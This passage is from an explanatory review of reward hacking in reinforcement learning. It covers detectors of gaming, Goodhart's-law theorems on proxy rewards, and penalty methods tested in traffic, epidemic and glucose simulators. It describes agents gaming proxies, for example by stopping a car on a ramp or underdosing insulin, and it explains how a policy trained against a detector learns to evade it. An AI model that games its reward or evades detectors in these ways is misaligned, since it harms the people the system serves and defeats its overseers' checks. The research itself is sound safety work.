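A more basic problem with these figures is that the first version of the paper reported exactly the same precision and recall on the same 2,156 episodes for a different detector. That version, which also had a different title, described a detector that combined six programs, each designed for one category of gaming. Both versions also report that mitigation reduced gaming by 54.6 per cent, but the mitigation in the first combined several changes to the rewards and the training, while the mitigation in the current one feeds the results of the stress tests back into training.

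Two different methods are unlikely to agree to a tenth of a percentage point on all three numbers. Unless the stress tests are largely the old detector renamed, the figures were probably carried over from that detector and don't measure the new method. They are therefore weak evidence that stress tests work in reinforcement learning, even if the idea is sensible.

The 2025 version has one result relevant to thresholds, although it concerns training time and not network size. It classed the onset of gaming as gradual (more than 200 episodes) in 67 per cent of cases, sudden (10 to 20 episodes) in 24 per cent and intermittent in 9 per cent. The proportions differed between algorithms, and 78 per cent of onsets were gradual under soft actor-critic, which Pan and colleagues used for insulin. The doubts about the paper's other figures apply here too, but if these are roughly right, sudden onsets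 are fairly common, though most are gradual.

### Training against the detector

Once a detector works reasonably well, the obvious next step is to penalise whatever it flags:

training reward = proxy reward − λ × suspicion score

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. Pan and colleagues suggest including a detector in training in this way, but warn that the policy will then be optimised against it, so the detector has to work even when the policy is learning to evade it. The suspicion score is now part of the reward, so the policy can game it like any other proxy.

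The detectors in Polynomaly would be easy to evade. An agent penalised for its mean distance from the trusted policy can behave normally at almost every step and deviate only at the few that matter most, as a government does when it restricts early. An agent penalised for the range of that distance can deviate by the same amount at every step, which keeps the range at zero however large the deviation is. The agent doesn't need to understand the detector to evade it, because training reinforces whatever raises the combined reward.

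Evasion can also make a remedy look better than it is. If researchers use the same detector to train a policy and to count the remaining cases of gaming, they will count a policy that has learned to evade the detector as a success. A reported reduction in gaming therefore means little unless it is based on human review or a measure that played no part in training.

If a team keeps the detector out of training and uses it only to inspect finished policies, there is less pressure towards policies that evade it, but some remains. Suppose the detector catches 80 per cent of gaming policies and the team retrains from scratch each time a policy fails inspection. If the team's reward always produces gaming and the detector's misses are independent, the chance that a gaming policy passes within ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. The team would then deploy that policy with more confidence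 than if it had never run the test.

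## What the mathematics of Goodhart's law shows

A designer who can't rely on a detector might instead look for a proxy that is safe to optimise. Several groups have worked out mathematically when such a proxy exists and what makes the true reward fall when one doesn't.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the relation between a proxy and a goal:

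- *Regressional*: choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's errors.
- *Extremal*: optimisation pushes the system into unusual conditions where the old relation no longer holds.
- *Causal*: the designer's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal.
- *Adversarial*: another agent breaks the link while pursuing goals of its own.

Regressional errors often mean only that the designer gets less than the proxy suggests. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. If the goal and the noise both have mean zero and the same variance, a policy that scores 4 on the proxy has an expected goal value of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected value of 3. A higher score still means a better policy on average.

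*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimizing a proxy depends on how common very large errors in the proxy are. Suppose 1,000 policies have goal values spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the proxy is exactly right for all but one, chosen at random, whose score gets an extra 100 points from a bug. The 100 policies with the highest scores have an average goal value of about 9.5, but the top policy is the one with the bug, and its expected goal value is 5, no better than a random pick.

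El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when over-optimising the proxy is useless for the goal and *strong* when it is harmful. In the example, over-optimising would become harmful if the bug tended to favour bad policies, as the bug that halted the plane did in Riverraid. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to cases like this, where the error and the goal are not independent.

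Blocking the ramp is mainly an extremal failure. At 20 m/s a car covers a kilometre in 50 seconds, and losing 1 m/s adds about 2.5 seconds. A designer who has seen only ordinary traffic could reasonably treat speed and travel time as interchangeable measures. Extrapolating that rate to zero speed gives a travel time of 100 seconds, but a stationary car never arrives. Laidlaw and colleagues note that human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so ordinary traffic data would not have exposed the error.

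The traffic failure could also be called adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a *cobra effect*, named after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. It occurs when someone rewarded according to a metric raises it by changing something that had previously stayed constant. In ordinary traffic, cars on the ramp always keep moving, and the agent changed that. But their model assumes that whoever is rewarded already had a goal of their own before the incentive was introduced, and a newly trained policy has none. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reserves "adversarial" for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, and treats the models it tested as too weak to do so.

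*Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply as a system is scaled up. That fits the drops that Pan and colleagues reported, but the argument is informal and gives no way to predict where a drop will occur.

### Proxies that leave something out

The epidemic agent lost true reward because its proxy omitted political cost. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse this kind of omission in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world consists of L numbers, called attributes, and people's utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all be high at once, and each has a minimum value. The proxy rises with some attributes and doesn't depend on the rest. The agent keeps changing the world to raise the proxy, which either reaches its maximum or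 grows without limit.

Their example is a system that recommends content. People's utility is the sum of four values: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The proxy is the sum of only the first two. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The table uses these rules, with invented starting values and a floor of zero.

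| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Early on, the system trades a little diversity and well-being for large gains in revenue and engagement, which leaves people better off. Near the end, it removes the last whole point of both diversity and well-being to raise revenue and engagement by 0.07 each. The proxy still rises, so the system continues, and people end up worse off than when they started.

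Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if such a process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Utility can still end higher than it started. For example, if diversity and well-being could not fall below 3, utility would end at 18.8.

The main theorem gives a condition under which every incomplete proxy is dangerous. For every level of utility u, the set of achievable states with utility of at least u must be *compact*, which here means roughly that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. This condition holds if and only if, however low a utility someone names, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring utility down to that level or below it, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Diminishing returns help to produce this condition, because each further unit of revenue,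 for example, is worth less or takes more resources to produce than the one before.

In the epidemic, public consent is the omitted attribute, and restricting early gives up some of it for better health and shorter restrictions. The floor matters in the earlier two-government example too. Restricting early was better overall when political cost had a small enough weight, because the most the public could lose was then too small to outweigh the gains.

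The model also explains why the agent incurred a political penalty that it could have avoided with only a small loss on the proxy. An agent trained on the proxy will give up any amount of an attribute the proxy omits for even the smallest gain on the proxy.

The agent in this model always maximizes the proxy, so the theorem doesn't compare strong agents with weak ones. According to the 2020 NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reviewers also doubted how well the results apply to current real-world settings. Their doubts are reasonable because few real tasks come with a list of everything people care about and a formula for the trade-offs.

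Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two remedies. If the agent can hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain, but the agent must know what the designer left out. Alternatively, people can keep changing the proxy so that it rewards whatever would benefit them most at the time. In the table, they would reward revenue and engagement at first and stop the agent midway, when all four attributes matter equally. Changing the proxy works only if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

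### When two rewards never conflict

Skalse and colleagues ask a more general question: can a change that raises the proxy ever lower the true reward? Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair of rewards is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If it contains no such policies, the pair is *unhackable*. A tie under one reward does not count as a conflict.

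In their example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and the owner values each clean room at 1 point. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but switching to a choice of rooms with a higher proxy score never leaves the owner worse off. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

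The two-room proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose it tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads, averaging half a point on both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Switching from cleaning the kitchen to tossing the coin therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

This happens for almost every proxy, because return is a weighted sum. A policy's *occupancy measure*, η(s, a), is how often it visits state s and takes action a there, with later steps discounted. Its return is

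J(π) = Σ η(s, a) R(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The formula works like a shopping bill, with η as the quantities and R as the prices. Suppose a car earns 2 points a step for waiting two steps and then 10 points for merging, with γ = 0.9. Its discounted count is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for waiting and 0.81 for merging, so its return is 1.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 10 = 11.9. A designer who changes the reward changes only the prices.

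With these counts as coordinates, each policy is a point, and each reward has a direction in which return rises fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some step raises return under one and lowers it under the other. For example, if the rewards are x + y and x, a step that adds 1 to x and subtracts 2 from y lowers the first reward by 1 and raises the second by 1. If the agent can adjust its behaviour slightly in every direction, it can take a small version of such a step, so the pair is hackable.

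Skalse and colleagues' theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and policies that choose actions from the current state alone. On a given set of these policies, a reward is *trivial* if every policy earns the same return, and two rewards are *equivalent* if they rank the policies in the same order. If the set contains an open set, which roughly means a region where every action probability can vary a little, then any two non-trivial rewards that form an unhackable pair on the full set are equivalent on it.

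The set of all stochastic policies contains such a region. A proxy for that set is therefore unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards is constant across policies. These exceptions are of little use to a designer, because a constant proxy gives training nothing to reinforce, and a designer who could write an equivalent reward would hardly need a proxy.

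The theorem still applies if the set includes only policies whose proxy return is within some fixed margin of the best, or only nearly deterministic policies, because both sets contain open regions.

The result is different for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a small environment. This invented example has three policies, and two numbers, x and y, describe how each one behaves.

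| Policy | x | y | True reward, x + y | Proxy, x | Proxy, x + 0.5y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The proxy x ranks C above B, reversing their true order, so it is hackable. The proxy x + 0.5y makes B and C tie. It isn't equivalent to the true reward, but it never reverses the true order, so it is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that finite sets of policies always allow a proxy of this kind. Their proof gradually changes the true reward towards one that reverses the order of two policies, and stops when two policies tie.

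Their theorem required only two policies with different occupancy measures, which is too weak a condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects it by requiring that the policies' occupancy measures, treated as points, do not all lie on one line. Along a line, any non-trivial reward either always rises or always falls, so two such rewards rank all pairs of policies the same way or all pairs in opposite ways.

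Even if B and C tie on the proxy x + 0.5y, training can lower the true reward when the agent can mix its behaviour. Suppose it follows B in 95 per cent of runs and A in the rest. This mixture scores 2.85 on the proxy and 3.8 on the true reward, while C scores 3 on both. Training could therefore move the agent from the mixture to C.

A proxy can be hackable without doing harm, though. The halted plane made the pacifist reward in Riverraid hackable, yet true reward did not fall as networks grew. Nearly all nine of Pan and colleagues' proxies were probably hackable in this sense, so the theorem can't distinguish the five that did harm from the four that didn't. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related point that hackability doesn't determine whether the trained policy is good or bad.

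### Policies as points in a polytope

Karwowski and colleagues use the same geometry to explain how true reward can rise and then fall during training. In a finite environment, the points for all possible policies fill a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape like a triangle or a cube but usually with far more dimensions. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. Maximising a reward means going as far as possible in that reward's direction, so at least one corner is always optimal.

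Suppose policies A, B and C are the corners of a triangle, at (0, 0), (2, 2) and (3, 0). The true reward is again x + y and the proxy is x. Training starts at (1, 0.5) and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| Point | Proxy, x | True reward, x + y |
|---|---|---|
| Start, (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Edge between B and C, (2.75, 0.5) | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Corner C, (3, 0) | 3 | 3.0 |
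| Corner B, (2, 2), never reached | 2 | 4.0 |

Training first moves the policy straight to the right, which raises x without changing y, so both rewards rise. At (2.75, 0.5) it reaches the edge of the triangle, beyond which no policy exists. The only way to increase x further is to move along the edge towards C, which lowers y by 2 for each unit of x gained. Along this edge, the proxy rises from 2.75 to 3, while the true reward falls from 3.25 to 3.

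The fall of 0.25 is small compared with the gap of 1 between the final policy and corner B, which is worth 4. An experimenter who tracked the true reward during training would see the fall, but would have to train another agent on the true reward to discover the gap.

Karwowski and colleagues show that the true reward can fall after training reaches an edge only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the edge. In the triangle, these angles are 45 and about 27 degrees. In a larger polytope, training reaches one boundary after another, and the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular shrinks. A fall therefore becomes more likely as optimisation continues, but it is less likely if the proxy points in nearly the same direction as the true reward.

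The corners also explain why a small change in a reward can produce very different behaviour. Suppose the proxy is x + wy. Corner B scores 2 + 2w and corner C scores 3, so they tie when w is 0.5. At w = 0.49 the optimum is C, with a true reward of 3, and at w = 0.51 it is B, with a true reward of 4. This change in w turns the proxy's direction by less than one degree, but it moves the optimal policy from one end of an edge to the other.

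Such a jump can do far more harm than it does here. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a large reward, M, for reaching the final goal and a much smaller one for an intermediate step. An agent that heads for the goal then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state, which lowers its average reward. Staying at the intermediate step gives a higher average, M/20, so the optimal policy for the proxy stays there.

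### How often it happens, and when to stop

To see how common these falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small artificial environments, including grids, branching trees and random networks of up to 512 states. In each one, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions. They then raised the *optimisation pressure*, a setting that takes the policy from random behaviour at its lowest value to the best possible proxy return at its highest.

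The true reward dropped from an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. That rate is a poor guide to how often real designs fail, because designers don't make rewards by blending random numbers and the count includes very small drops. It also can't be compared with Pan and colleagues' five falls in nine, which came from hand-built proxies and networks of different sizes. The patterns are more informative. Drops tended to be larger when the angle between the rewards was wider, and slightly larger when agents gave more weight to later rewards. The number of states made no clear difference.

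Since the true reward rises before it falls, a designer could avoid the fall by stopping in time. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for this that never looks at the true reward. The designer first has to set an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the two rewards. Training then stops before the first step for which

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction)

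Distance here means distance between occupancy measures. In the triangle, the proxy's direction has length 1, and with θ at 45 degrees the right-hand side is 0.71. Moving straight to the right gains 1 unit of proxy per unit of distance, which is above 0.71, so training continues. Moving along the edge gains 0.25 over a distance of 0.56, or 0.45 per unit, which is below 0.71, so training stops at the edge, where the true reward is 3.25.

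This rule prevented every drop in the experiment, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. The losses varied widely. In the random networks, the mean loss was about 10 per cent, but the median was about 0.1 per cent.

The losses arise because the rule stops training whenever any true reward within the angle θ of the proxy could fall. Suppose the true reward in the triangle were x − y, which is also 45 degrees from the proxy. Moving to C would then raise it from 2.25 to 3, but the rule would still stop training at the edge.

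Choosing θ is hard because a designer who knew the true reward well enough to measure the angle might not need a proxy. If the designer guessed 20 degrees in the triangle example, the right-hand side would be 0.34, training would continue to C, and the true reward would fall. Occupancy measures are also hard to obtain in a large simulator, since estimating them from rollouts can take a lot of computation and give noisy results. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that if checking the true reward takes a lot of resources, a designer could check it only when the rule would otherwise stop training, use the result to improve the proxy, and then continue.

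### Gaming relative to a reference policy

A designer might be happy with a run that ends at C, since it doubles the true reward from 1.5 to 3. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore judge a trained policy against a *reference policy*, such as an imitation of ordinary human driving.

A *correlated proxy* is a reward that correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. This definition excludes absurd choices, such as the negative of the true reward, but allows the two rewards to differ by any amount in situations that the reference policy never reaches.

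Gaming then occurs when a policy π, optimised for a correlated proxy, earns less true reward R than the reference policy does:

J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R)

Here, a proxy is hackable if an optimal policy for it earns a lower true reward than the reference policy. In the epidemic simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues' reference policy had a true reward of −12.26, while their proxy-trained agent had −29.57, so the agent was gaming its proxy reward.

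The three groups' tests can give different answers about the same triangle. The last row assumes that the proxy meets the correlation requirement.

| Source | Test | Answer for the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | Do the rewards put any two policies in opposite orders? | Yes, B and C |
| Karwowski and colleagues | Does the true reward rise and then fall under optimisation? | Yes, from 3.25 to 3.0 |
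| Laidlaw and colleagues | Is the best policy for the proxy worse than the reference policy? | No if the reference is the starting point, yes if it is B |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of hackability, the reference test, less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. Any proxy that fails the reference test also fails Skalse and colleagues' test, unless the reference policy itself ties for the best proxy return. Some proxies fail only Skalse and colleagues' test, so the reference test is more useful for telling dangerous proxies from merely imperfect ones.

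The definition's weakness is that whether an agent counts as gaming depends on the reference policy. In the eleven-car example, stopping on the ramp counts as gaming if the reference policy merges smoothly, but not if it merges clumsily, because clumsy merging made journeys even longer than stopping did. A designer with a poor reference policy could therefore conclude that an agent is not gaming even though it leaves a driver stranded. The definition still has a practical advantage, because Laidlaw and colleagues used it to derive a lower bound on the true reward and a training method based on that bound.

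### No theorem about network size

Pan and colleagues' most worrying claim was that true reward drops sharply once a network passes a certain size. None of these theorems includes network size. The closest equivalent is Karwowski and colleagues' optimisation pressure, but they computed policies directly, without neural networks, and raised the pressure on a single agent that could already carry out every policy in the polytope.

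In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) connect harm with capability. They point out that a humanoid robot with an untrained network will fall over, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes will cause a catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results.

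That result matches the general pattern in the simulators, but in the proof, a "capable" agent is one that knows its environment and picks the best possible policy for the proxy. A network with ten times as many parameters as another may be no closer to that ideal.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a theorem that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation of the proxy gets stronger. This point, which the paper calls the hacking threshold, is a level of optimisation rather than a model size. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) proposes a capability threshold, beyond which agents stop merely gaming an evaluation and start to degrade it. This second threshold is a conjecture with a partial analysis, and it concerns a more drastic change than gaming a proxy by parking on a ramp.

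The triangle suggests how a size threshold might arise. Suppose a small network can produce A, B and mixtures of the two, but not C. Its best policy for the proxy x is B, with a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 4. A larger network that can also produce C will switch to C abruptly, which raises the proxy reward to 3 and cuts the true reward to 3.

But this explanation assumes that the harmful policy needs a larger network, which a theorem would have to prove. Even a tiny network can surely stop a car on the ramp, but perhaps it seldom learns to, because the parked car speeds up traffic that the agent mostly can't see. A proof would then have to establish which policies training finds at each network size, whereas the polytope contains every possible policy, whether or not training would find it. Skalse and colleagues assumed nothing about the path that training takes, because researchers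 still understand the optimisation of deep networks poorly.

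## Experiments that try to prevent gaming in the same simulators

The theorems don't establish which policies training will find, so preventing gaming means changing the training and testing the result. Three groups have done this in the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators. Laidlaw and colleagues penalise an agent for reaching situations that a reference policy rarely reaches. Liu and colleagues train the agent against the worst true reward consistent with what the designer knows about the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeatedly correct the proxy using comparisons between runs. All three groups use the reversed glucose task, in which health is the true reward and cost is the proxy.

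### A lower bound on the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that a positive correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy limits how badly a new policy π can do. With R as the true reward and P as the proxy,

[J(π, R) − J(π_ref, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × { [J(π, P) − J(π_ref, P)] / σ_P − √[(1 − r²) χ²] }

Here J is the average reward per step, with later steps discounted. Each σ is the standard deviation of a reward from step to step under the reference policy, and dividing by it puts the two rewards on a common scale. The left side is the gain in true reward over the reference policy. The first term in the braces on the right is the gain in proxy reward, and the second is a deduction for behaving differently from the reference policy. The deduction shrinks as r approaches 1.

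The difference in behaviour is the *chi-squared divergence* between the two occupancy measures, scaled so that each adds up to 1:

χ² = Σ η(s, a)² / η_ref(s, a) − 1

The divergence is zero if the policies behave identically and infinite if the new policy does something that the reference never does. It also depends heavily on how rare a behaviour was under the reference policy. Suppose a car stands still on the ramp in 10 per cent of the reference policy's steps and 20 per cent of the new policy's, and nothing else changes. Then √χ² is 0.33. If the share instead rises from 1 to 11 per cent, √χ² is about 1, three times as large for the same ten-point increase.

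When the correlation is weak, the bound guarantees improvement only for a narrow range of proxy gains. Measured in standard deviations, the gain in proxy reward cannot exceed √χ², so the right side is positive only if the gain is between √(1 − r²) × √χ² and √χ². The new policy therefore has to achieve at least 44 per cent of the largest gain possible at that distance when r = 0.9, and at least 87 per cent when r = 0.5.

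A negative bound means that the true reward may have fallen, not that it has. The reference policy has a bound of exactly zero, so a procedure that perfectly maximised the right side, with the correct r, could never get a lower true reward than the reference. It might not do better either, since Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which a better policy exists but no policy has a positive bound.

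For training, they drop the constants and maximise

J(π, P) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_P √(1 − r²)

### Why similar doses are not enough

Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but it usually compares the probabilities of *actions*. In the glucose task, this comparison misses the harm from small insulin shortfalls that add up. Suppose the reference policy gives slightly too much insulin at half of its doses and slightly too little at the other half, and each error moves glucose by 1 mg/dL. A cheaper policy gives slightly too little at 55 per cent of its doses and slightly too much at the rest, so glucose rises by an average of 0.1 mg/dL per dose. At 288 doses a day, that adds about 200 mg/dL in a week if neither policy corrects for it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' runs last 20 days.

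A penalty on occupancy detects the drift because the cheaper policy spends much of its time at glucose levels that the reference policy hardly ever reaches. Penalties based on action probabilities can fail outside insulin dosing too. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any such penalty, there is an environment in which the penalised score rises while the true reward falls.

They also prefer chi-squared to the more common Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancies. If an agent visits a situation 100 times as often as the reference does, each visit adds about 4.6 to the KL divergence but about 100 to chi-squared. The agent can more easily earn enough proxy reward to offset the smaller KL penalty.

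### Estimating occupancy with a second network

Nobody can tabulate how often a policy visits every possible traffic jam or glucose history. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a *discriminator*, a network that looks at one state and action and estimates which of the two policies produced it. Its output d minimises

(mean of log(1 + e^−d) over the agent's steps) + (mean of log(1 + e^d) over the reference's steps)

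A perfect discriminator outputs d = log(η/η_ref), so e^d estimates the ratio between the two occupancies. If a situation appears 30 times in a sample of the agent's steps and 10 times in an equally large sample of the reference's, the perfect discriminator gives e^d = 3.

Each round of training then has five steps:

1. Run the agent and the reference policy in the simulator.
2. Update the discriminator on both sets of runs.
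3. Estimate χ² as the mean of e^d − 1 over the agent's steps.
4. Subtract (λ/√χ²) × e^d from the proxy reward at each of the agent's steps.
5. Update the agent with PPO.

This resembles adding a Polynomaly detector to the training reward, which gives the agent an incentive to evade it. The discriminator is harder to evade because it keeps learning from the agent's latest behaviour.

Laidlaw and colleagues capped the estimated penalty because it sometimes became so large that training broke down. This weakens the link to the theorem. In theory, a single visit to a situation that the reference never reaches makes the penalty infinite. With the cap, such a visit adds only a fixed penalty, which a large enough gain in proxy reward could outweigh.

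### What the penalty achieved

In the traffic, epidemic and glucose tasks, each agent started as a copy of the reference policy, unlike the agents in Pan and colleagues' experiment. An agent that ended up blocking the ramp had therefore begun by driving much as people do. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the version and strength of each penalty that worked best.

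| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy with a penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.94 |
| Proxy with a penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 | Same as for actions |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not tested |

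The penalty on occupancy prevented gaming in all three simulators, and the agents did better than the reference. It closed about 84 per cent of the gap between the reference and agents trained on the true reward in traffic, 86 per cent in glucose and 21 per cent in the epidemic. A penalty on actions did nearly as well in traffic but was essentially no better than the reference in the other two tasks.

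The penalty may have helped little in the epidemic because the best policy probably behaves very differently from the reference policy, and penalising distance discourages the agent from moving that far. The reference policy imitates a mixture of real and hand-written government strategies, and an agent trained on the true reward lost only about a fifth as much as the reference policy. The theory supports using chi-squared to measure distance, but the epidemic score of −10.24 came from a KL penalty. The best chi-squared version scored −10.68 and recovered 16 per cent of the gap.

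Training on the true reward doesn't always produce the highest score, so these percentages are approximate. In a toy grid where a robot waters tomatoes, an agent trained with the penalty on a flawed proxy scored 9.17, while one trained on the true reward scored 8.54.

For the language model, the proxy was a reward network with 70 million parameters, and the true reward was a network with 8 billion. Each prompt and answer counts as one complete decision, so penalising actions and penalising occupancy are equivalent. Chi-squared did slightly better than the usual KL penalty, at 16.94 against 16.81, and was more reliable. When another language model compared the trained models' answers with the reference model's, one of the five KL runs won only 12 per cent of the comparisons, while every chi-squared run won at least 52 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on the 8-billion-parameter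 reward because they found that, with enough optimisation, the language model could game it too.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The scores above come from the strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer in the field could not choose it this way, because they could not measure true reward. The full results for one version, chi-squared on states and actions, show how much the true reward depends on strength, which here means λ divided by σ_P.

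| Strength | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −59.11 | −27.16 | −164.0 |
| 0.02 | −58.21 | −11.17 | −127.0 |
| 0.05 | −54.35 | −11.65 | −93.3 |
| 0.1 | −1.35 | −12.02 | −55.2 |
| 0.2 | −1.15 | −12.18 | −47.5 |
| 0.5 | −1.38 | −12.34 | −50.9 |
| 1 | −1.85 | −12.20 | −113.3 |
| *Reference policy* | *−2.28* | *−12.26* | *−72.6* |

In traffic, halving the strength from 0.1 to 0.05 changed the median score from good to very poor. Even at 0.1, scores varied so widely that at least one of the five runs must have scored very badly. Scores on the glucose task declined more gradually, which fits the earlier pattern of sudden changes on the ramp and gradual ones in insulin dosing.

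The table also partly answers the objection that the researchers needed the true reward to choose the strength. A designer who had picked 0.2 for all three tasks without checking the true reward would have beaten the reference in each, though barely in the epidemic task. But the theorem recommends a strength of √(1 − r²), which equals 0.2 only if the correlation r is about 0.98.

The last glucose score is odd because a stronger penalty should bring the agent closer to the reference, yet at full penalty strength the agent did much worse than the reference it started from. The most likely explanation is that a large λ magnified errors in the discriminator's estimates until they overwhelmed the rest of the reward.

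### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues start from the fact that a designer doesn't know the true reward. They consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and look for the policy whose *lowest* score across all of them is as high as possible:

max over π of [ min over R of J(π, R) ]

One can picture an opponent who sees the policy and then picks the most damaging reward allowed. Searching through infinitely many rewards would be hopeless, but the inner problem has an exact solution. If p is the agent's average proxy reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the agent should maximise

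r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)

This looks much like Laidlaw and colleagues' objective, with two changes. The penalty no longer includes the part of the agent's departure that the gain in proxy reward accounts for, which is why p² appears under the root. The weight on the penalty relative to the proxy is also √(1 − r²)/r instead of √(1 − r²), which makes a large difference when the correlation is weak:

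| Correlation r | Weight in the distance penalty | Weight in worst-case training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 9.95 |

The two formulas nevertheless agree on which policies are guaranteed to beat the reference, because both are positive exactly when p is greater than √(1 − r²) × √χ². Worst-case training changes how training ranks the policies, including those with no guarantee, but it doesn't enlarge the set of guaranteed improvements.

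The method did far better than the distance penalty on the method's own measure, the agents' worst-case score. In standard deviations of reward, the scores were −268 with the method and −19,600 with the penalty in traffic, −63 and −5.3 million in the epidemic, and −1.7 and −27.5 in glucose.

These comparisons make both methods look better than they are, because a policy that copied the reference would score 0. The agents again started from the reference in these three tasks, so training lowered their worst-case score from 0, which could not have happened if the optimisation had worked as intended. The very large negative scores also depend on very strange rewards that happen to penalise exactly what the agent does differently from the reference.

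Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such rewards may be implausible and offer a second version in which the opponent can only change the weights on a list of known quantities, such as speed, acceleration and headway. When the opponent was limited to the quantities in the proxy, agents trained this way had worst-case scores of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the epidemic. When the opponent could use the quantities in the true reward, including commute time and political cost, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee therefore failed when the designer had left something out of the list, which is the same flaw that makes these two proxies harmful.

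### Visits to places the reference never goes

In the same experiments, agents trained with the earlier method, using Laidlaw and colleagues' code, still spent about one step in 2,600 in the traffic simulator in situations that the reference policy never reached. The theorem gives no protection in those situations.

Liu and colleagues blame an undertrained discriminator. Its loss in the traffic task stayed near 1.4 throughout, about the same as random guessing (2 × ln 2, or about 1.39). With many more updates per round, the loss fell to around 0.2 and the number of unfamiliar steps roughly halved. The cap on the penalty may also have contributed to the problem. Worst-case training reduced the number of unfamiliar steps in the traffic task to zero.

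In the epidemic and glucose tasks, the discriminators detected no unfamiliar situations under any method. This is weak evidence that none occurred, since Liu and colleagues warn that their discriminator may be unable to recognise rare ones.

Better-trained discriminators did not always produce better policies. The table gives the true reward in Liu and colleagues' runs. The reference policy for traffic scores −1,004 in this table but −2,280 in the earlier results, so the two sets of traffic scores are evidently on different scales.

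| Policy | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 |
| Distance penalty, original discriminator | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 |
| Distance penalty, better-trained discriminator | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 |
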